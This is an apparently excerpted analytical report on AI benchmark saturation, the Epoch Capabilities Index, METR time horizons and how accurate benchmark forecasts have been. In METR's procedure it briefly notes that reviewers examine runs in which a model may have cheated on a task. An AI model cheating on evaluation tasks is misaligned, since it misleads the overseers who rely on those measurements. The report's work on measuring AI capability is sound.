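Benchmarks with items written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) were still unsaturated after years of use. Crowd-written tests like WinoGrande were more saturated, but they were also older, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from who wrote the items.

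Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the five best scores stay the same and the number of items goes up, the standard error falls and so does the index. Akhtar and colleagues recommend adding items to make a benchmark last. This makes the test more precise, but it doesn't create room for improvement if every good model already gets nearly all the items right.

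*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) uses a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once a model has scored at least 80%. Of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used, 27 met this standard. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar proportion, but this is mostly a coincidence, because the two methods classify individual tests differently. The 80% rule would count WinoGrande as saturated in 2020, when a fine-tuned T5 model had scored 84.6%, even though the record later rose by more than 11 points. It would not count LiveBench as saturated, although the top five models on that test are practically tied.

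The 80% rule also doesn't adjust for guessing. A score of 80% on a two-option test like WinoGrande is only 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The rule is useful to forecasters mainly as a quick sign that developers may soon stop reporting a test.

### Missing scores and replacement tests

Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models score highly on it. After 2023, the three companies adopted no new tests of commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension, but added many in maths, programming and the use of images.

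Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025, but could fill only 42% of the table. The later models had no WinoGrande scores, and the early models came out before newer tests such as GPQA existed.

Public leaderboards change their tests as well. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began ranking models on its Open LLM Leaderboard with six harder benchmarks, and WinoGrande was not among them. It announced the change in a post called *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. It retired the new version nine months later, in March 2025.

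A forecaster can't treat these gaps as random, because scores tend to go unreported as they approach the thresholds people want to forecast. The remaining scores can also mislead. On WinoGrande, a trend line from Claude 3 Opus's 88.5% in 2024 to DeepSeek's 81.5% in 2026 would suggest that models got worse, but the first score is few-shot and the second is zero-shot.

Even a complete record of scores near the ceiling is hard to extrapolate. Krakauer fitted several growth curves to the best scores over time on five benchmarks. For HumanEval, the best-fitting curve levels off at an impossible 104%. For two sets of maths problems, a straight line fitted best, and it would soon pass 100%.

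The replacement tests are also biased, because researchers choose them for being hard for current models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and calls a test "already dead" if the top model starts at 80%. It also quotes Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, as recommending questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. WinoGrande's creators took a milder approach when they removed the items that were easy for a 2019 model.

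This selection partly explains why most of the unsolved benchmarks in Deveci and Ataman's study are recent. Of the 25 on which no model had reached 80%, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. They reasonably see this as a sign of how quickly models master older tests. But developers adopt new tests largely because their models do badly on them, so the unsolved tests would be mostly recent even if progress were slow.

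### Mistaking a ceiling for a slowdown

Suppose a model's log odds on a test like WinoGrande, where chance is 50% and the ceiling is 97%, rise by one every year.

| Year | Log odds | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.5% | |
| 2 | 1 | 84.4% | 10.9 points |
| 3 | 2 | 91.4% | 7.0 points |
| 4 | 3 | 94.8% | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 4 | 96.2% | 1.4 points |
| 6 | 5 | 96.7% | 0.5 points |

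The underlying improvement is the same every year, but the yearly gain in score falls from 10.9 points to 0.5. With 1,267 items and independent measurements, the last two gains aren't statistically significant. A forecaster who looked only at the scores might conclude that progress had almost stopped by year 5.

People can interpret a plateau in benchmark scores differently, as press coverage of Hugging Face's new leaderboard shows. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face's updated leaderboard shakes up the AI evaluation game* linked the plateau to a slowdown in breakthroughs. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, another report on the same change, explained that models were approaching human performance on popular tests, which leaves less room for scores to rise however fast models improve.

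Converting scores to log odds corrects for the flattening in principle, but not in practice once the score is close to the ceiling. In year 5, the standard error is about half a point. A score measured half a point too low would make the model seem half a year behind its true position, and one measured half a point too high would make it seem a full year ahead. An error of half a point in the assumed ceiling would have a similar effect. Testing the same models on a harder benchmark is a better check, because their scores there are not yet close to the ceiling.

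### Mistaking well-chosen tests for acceleration

How quickly models saturate a new test depends partly on how close they already were to saturating it when it came out. Treating that speed as evidence that progress is accelerating is therefore the opposite mistake. Suppose again that log odds rise by one a year, this time on tests where guessing scores zero and the ceiling is 100%.

| Best model's score when the test comes out | Years until a model scores 95% |
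|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 30% | 3.8 |

If researchers used to publish tests that were far beyond the models of the time and now publish ones that are barely out of reach, the time to saturation could fall from ten years to four even if AI progress had not sped up. Conversely, if everyone took Press's advice and wrote much harder questions, new tests would take longer to saturate, and steady progress would look like a slowdown.

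Tests also differ in how sharply scores rise. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* reproduces a chart in which models' scores on PhD-level science questions rose from 33% to 70%, about expert level, in 15 months. If each question had four options, the log odds rose by about 2 a year, roughly six times the rate on WinoGrande between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This doesn't mean that progress had become six times faster, because when a test's items are all about equally hard, a small increase in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

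Choosing items because one model fails them can make another model look better when it isn't. Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions, of which 100 are too hard for any current model, and any current model has a 90% chance of answering each of the others correctly. One model fails about 190 questions, the 100 hard ones and about 90 others that it missed by chance. If researchers build a new test from those 190, that model scores zero, but a second model of exactly the same ability will get about 81 of them right and score about 43%.

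Some popular charts add to the impression of acceleration. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) sets the first AI score on each test at −100 and human performance at 0. If people score 90% and the first AI scored 20%, a gain of ten percentage points raises the line by 14 units. If the first AI scored 80%, the same gain raises it by 100 units, to human level. Newer tests can therefore have steeper lines just because models were already close to people when the tests came out.

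AI progress may be accelerating, and Epoch AI found strong evidence that it is on three of four measures of capability. However, the speed at which successive benchmarks saturate is poor evidence of acceleration. To check for it, a forecaster needs early and late models measured on the same scale, but developers seldom run old tests on new models, and hardly anyone runs new tests on old ones.

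## Joining benchmarks into one scale

Forecasters have used two measures to compare early and late models on the same scale. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, using the models they have in common to link them. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. Several forecasts of general AI now start from one of these measures.

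### Linking tests through shared models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability around that point. A steep benchmark saturates quickly, while a shallow one can be used to compare models over a wider range of capability.

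A small example shows how this connects models that never took the same test. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 73% | not run |
| Middle | 95% | 27% |
| Late | not run | 73% |

1. Set the difficulty of the easy test to 0. The early model's 73% has log odds of about 1 and the middle model's 95% has log odds of about 3, so their capabilities are 1 and 3.
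2. The middle model's 27% on the hard test has log odds of −1. The hard test must therefore be one unit above that model, at 4.
3. The late model's 73% on the hard test has log odds of 1, which puts its capability at 5.

The late model is four units ahead of the early one. For the missing scores, the formula predicts 99% for the late model on the easy test and 5% for the early model on the hard one.

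Running the easy test on the late model would hardly improve the estimate of its capability. At a score of 99.3%, one percentage point corresponds to about 1.5 units of capability, so ordinary noise in the score causes a large error in the estimate. On the hard test, where the late model scores 73%, a point corresponds to only 0.05 units. In a least-squares fit like Ho and colleagues', the hard test has nearly 900 times as much influence on the late model's estimate. Test makers can widen a benchmark's useful range by mixing easy and hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

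The link is also sensitive to small errors in the easy test's assumed maximum score. If faulty items cap that test at 97% rather than 100%, the middle model's 95% is much closer to the top than it looked, and the gap between the early and late models grows from 4 units to 4.9. Checking the late model's scores would not reveal the error.

Real data have many such links. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78% on a mock maths olympiad qualifier and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, which cover about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's private version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks,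 but so few results connect the internal and public data that its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

### WinoGrande as the zero point

Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predicted scores, so the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula therefore converts any capability directly into an expected WinoGrande score.

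| Model | Capability | Expected WinoGrande score | Reported few-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 90.7% | |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 92.5% | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93.4% | |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are 0.23 units apart on the combined scale. That is a clear difference, but it corresponds to only 1.8 points on WinoGrande, about the smallest gap the test can detect even when models are compared item by item.

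A model needs a capability of 2.75, a little above GPT-5's, to match the human baseline of 94%. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, the best models would have reached that level around October 2025, a few months before the date implied by the GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores with a 99% ceiling. The October date is rough because the formula allows scores from 0% to 100%, although guessing earns 50% on WinoGrande and invalid items probably cap scores near 97%. The formula also misses both known scores by about four points. Still, the estimate supports the suspicion that some model has passed 94% without anyone publishing the result.

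### Growth and efficiency on the index

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend gives 4.4 units by October 2028. A forecast made the same way in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have been slightly too low.

Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Its scale uses numbers that are easier to read, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, set to 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

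The scale can also separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models that differ in size but share a training recipe, which they could do for three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

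Subtracting 0.297 from the total of 0.55 leaves about 0.25 units a year for compute. That corresponds to compute growing by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, almost exactly the estimated rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the two parts of the calculation are consistent.

The sixfold figure itself is much less secure, because k is estimated from four models in each generation.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
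|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A lower k raises the estimated improvement from better methods, because it attributes more of the progress to them and makes each unit of progress equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year, and a forecaster who uses the sixfold figure in a projection should include that range.

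When the trend is allowed to change pace, the best fit has growth rising from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in April 2024. On simulated data, the same procedure detected a true doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also found a speedup in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. Given that false positive rate, the April 2024 break on its own is only a reason to look further.

### The time horizon

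METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work, which have an everyday meaning that units on the capability index lack. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

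METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or times from quality checks.
2. It gives the model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers examine runs in which the model may have cheated.
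3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the task's length and h the horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the index's formula, with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But the difficulties here come from timing people, so the scale doesn't depend on which models took which tests.

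A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR once estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% (reported by Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*) and about four hours at 80% (reported by Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). These figures give a β of about 0.69, so the odds of success double each time the task length halves. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about ten minutes.

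Nobody has measured that last figure. METR says measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation supports Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar. An employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 would get a very different impression from the ten-minute figure than from the 16-hour one.

### How fast horizons have grown

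Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. They projected that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times.

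| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged set | Growth per year on the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |

The long-run rate hardly changed, but the recent rate became a fifth faster. Its new doubling time is just inside the original interval of 129 to 211 days. Individual models' time horizons also changed, and *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

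The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling rate. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings. AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the summer of 2027 if each takes 131 days.

The two scales agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizons, and obtained

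horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives time horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's figures. The fit explains 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The yearly gain of 0.55 units corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months.

Long extrapolations with this formula need care, however. For the 4.4 units projected for October 2028, Ho and colleagues report a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives roughly 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours, so the comparison depends on which kind of week is meant. An error of 0.1 units in capability also changes the result by 45%.

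### The ceiling of METR's tasks

Time horizons were meant to avoid saturation because tasks can be any length, but any particular set of tasks has a longest one. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached this limit the same month. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper bound on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest available. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

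To illustrate the problem, the next table gives the success rates that three different horizons would produce if the odds of success doubled each time the task length halved.

| Length of task | Horizon of 5 hours | Horizon of 12 hours | Horizon of 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| 8 hours | 38% | 60% | 89% |
| 40 hours | 11% | 23% | 62% |

One-hour tasks barely distinguish a model with a 12-hour time horizon from one whose horizon is more than five times as long. Tasks that take a working week would distinguish them easily, but METR had almost none. On ten eight-hour tasks, the first model would be expected to succeed at six and the second at nine, and much of that difference could be due to luck.

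In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus thinks too much was made of this, because the same tasks can still measure much longer horizons at 80% success. He is right that they can, since a four-hour horizon is well within their range. For strong models, the 80% figure is therefore the better one to track, at least until it reaches the same limit.

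Some forecasters have filled the gap by converting index scores into horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. He also reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours. No one has tested a model on enough tasks of that length to check the conversion.

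METR has tried two remedies. In July 2026 it proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. People had needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%. This measure has no pass mark to saturate, but it rests on one project and a very uncertain estimate of what the human work cost.

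Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the larger revision on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. So the trend continued after the old tasks ran out, at least for work that a computer can check.

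### One number for many abilities

Both scales treat ability as a single quantity. Ho and colleagues knew this was false but assumed it because it was the simplest approach that might work. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explains an average of 81% of the variation, which is a good fit for a single measure of ability.

Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Greg Burnham analysed much the same data and found that two numbers together explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly the capability that the index measures. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", which is high for models that are strong at code but weak at vision and maths. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight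 without adding any information.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an older group of question-answering tests. It also places several levels of human skill on each scale. By summer 2026, AI models had passed every human level on scientific knowledge, roughly matched skilled generalists on agentic work, and were still behind human experts on fluid intelligence, where the trend would pass the top human levels in 2027 and 2028. One overall score would have hidden these differences and given a single date for "human level" instead of several. The dates are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the statistical model settled on a different solution, which shifts the dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

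*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection. Benchmarks may show which of two models is better without showing how much better, and then questions about the speed of progress have no answer. The index's own formula bears this out. Write X for e^C and Y for e^D, and it becomes

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

Every predicted score stays the same, but while C rises by a steady 0.55 a year, X grows by 73% a year. Benchmark results can't support one description over the other, so it makes no sense to ask whether they show linear or exponential progress. A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale, because it bends the line on both.

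Measuring in hours only partly answers the objection. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks and going from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks both double the length, but one step may require more new ability than the other.

### Whether human times are comparable

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data and finds that, overall, the logarithm of the time a task takes humans predicts well how difficult it is for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, difficulty rises more slowly with human time than usual. The best models moved through this range between 2023 and 2024, when horizons grew from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40. Horizons may have grown so quickly in those years partly because difficulty rose more slowly across these tasks.

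Individual tasks can be much further off. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) observes that AI can't do some spatial puzzles that people find trivial, but quickly does other work that would take a person extremely long. It still says the clear trend is a sign that METR is measuring something real.

The human times are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

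This makes sense, because multiplying all the times by the same factor shifts the trend line without tilting it. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves the date for any horizon by about five months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, those tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have been growing faster than reported. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

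Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is very small and consists largely of METR's peers. METR's description of the sample partly supports this, since most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they were unusually fast, the horizons understate how long a typical programmer would take. That would seriously weaken a claim that AI can do a given number of hours of an ordinary employee's work, but by the same reasoning it should have little effect on how fast the horizons grow.

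Longer tasks make all of this harder, because timing even a few people on a month-long project is slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from the performance of AI models instead of running a new study for each benchmark, which could extend the scale cheaply. But times estimated from AI performance can't be evidence that human time predicts difficulty for AI, so testing that claim will still require timing people on a sample of the long tasks.

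### Clean tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which include having no other people or agents involved, loose limits on resources and light penalties for mistakes. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it. In other fields it found similar exponential growth in horizons, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

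Automatically checked tests also favour AI because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a program can check the result, so these tests track the skills that are improving fastest. Epoch AI makes the same reservation about its finding that progress has accelerated, which came from measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Results on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update support the concern. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

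OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports its agents' success rates on its own researchers' work, grouped by how long each task would take a person. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. On METR's tasks, a model had already passed a 50% success rate that spring at a task length of about 16 hours.

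Naam estimates the 80% horizon on this internal work at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after a generous allowance for impossible tasks and broken tools, and at nine minutes for Google. The horizons converted from index scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He takes this as proof that the famous charts are wrong about real work.

Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI count hours differently. METR times people who are new to the task, and according to Naam, a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as an hour for METR could then count as six minutes at OpenAI, and messiness and other factors would have to explain the remaining three- or fourfold gap. The level of METR's horizons is therefore a poor guide to how much of a researcher's workday AI can take over, though the mismatch is smaller than Naam's ratios suggest.

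His other claim, that real-world horizons are growing more slowly, depends on the success rate used. Logistic curves drawn through OpenAI's two bands of task length give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough because there are only two bands, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. They suggest that OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's cleaner tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

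## How accurate benchmark forecasts have been

Forecasters have been publishing dated predictions of benchmark scores since at least 2019, and enough of those dates have passed to check their accuracy. They have underestimated scores more often than overestimated them, though they have clearly missed in both directions. How bad a miss looks depends on the measure used.

### Points, time and calibration

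The simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is its error in percentage points. If a forecaster expected 60% by the end of the year and the best model scored 72%, the forecast was 12 points too low. Another measure is the time between the date the forecaster expected a model to reach 60% and the date one did. As the WinoGrande projections showed, a forecast can be close on one measure and far off on the other.

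Many forecasters give a probability distribution instead of one number, which makes it possible to check their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of results fall inside their 80% intervals. A forecaster can be well calibrated but give intervals too wide to be useful, so forecasting sites also use a log score, the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave the actual result. A score of zero means the forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range.

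Checking calibration takes many independent questions, and questions about AI benchmarks aren't independent. A new training method can raise scores in maths, programming and science together, so someone who underestimates progress on one test will probably underestimate it on the others. This problem affects the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that later occurred.

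| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the maths olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. If the results all depended on the same thing, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The superforecasters may therefore have made one bad mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones. Similarly, a forecaster who gets five benchmarks right in one year may have made only one good guess about that pace.

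### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, and offered prize money for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards faster or slower progress, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that could have been chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific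 simulations.

About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread of probability, but the average log score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Forecasts made two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead. When forecasters expected too much progress, they tended to be far off. The result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th, although for a calibrated forecaster it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

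An analysis of 64 AI questions from two years earlier had found weak signs that forecasters had the opposite bias and expected too much progress. The finding about benchmarks is firmer because it comes from comparing types of question within one tournament, but most of those questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results.

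The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video-recognition test, but slower than expected on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

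The MATH result came from the model Minerva, which its developers announced on June 30, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of 38 points too low. The error is less sensitive to the deadline when measured in time. The forecasters had expected a score above 50% in 2025, about three years later than it happened.

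Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which explains some of the failure. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result without the limit. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that his interval would still have missed the result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, for a MATH forecast without the limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

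Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) checks them. The MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worse, despite having an extra month of information. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods should give 74.2%. The true MMLU score was again far outside their distribution.

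He had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models would also be trained on more data. He acknowledges that two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill. The wording of the question also matters. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a tool that ran code, but the rules, which one commenter traced to early 2022, excluded calculators.

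### The survey for 2025

The largest test so far is a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, and the last column shows the share that contained the result.

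| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

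On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, so scores aren't percentages. The jumps in scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath soon after the survey opened came from OpenAI's announcement of o3.

About 81% of all the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. But they covered only five results, all from the same year, so this is weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast in a year with a bigger surprise. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% of the intervals contained the result, and the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the actual figure. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts had been too low on benchmarks and slightly too high on economic measures.

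The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the result partly by luck, because people who answered before o3 were about 30% too low and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The later group also started from OpenAI's own figure of about 24% for o3, but the model scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, which decided the question.

On Cybench, many forecasters thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because good results on hacking tasks would attract scrutiny. Some also cited the difficulty of the tasks but didn't look at the trend in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters overestimated progress. They reasoned, plausibly, that companies were competing on the test, that its tasks suited reasoning models, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start climbing.

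Forecasters may have misjudged how high scores on SWE-bench Verified could go. The models that Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required a single model to solve more than all of them combined. Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems explain the result, since only 5% to 10% seem to be faulty, which would still allow scores of 90% or more. Some of the remaining problems were therefore probably hard.

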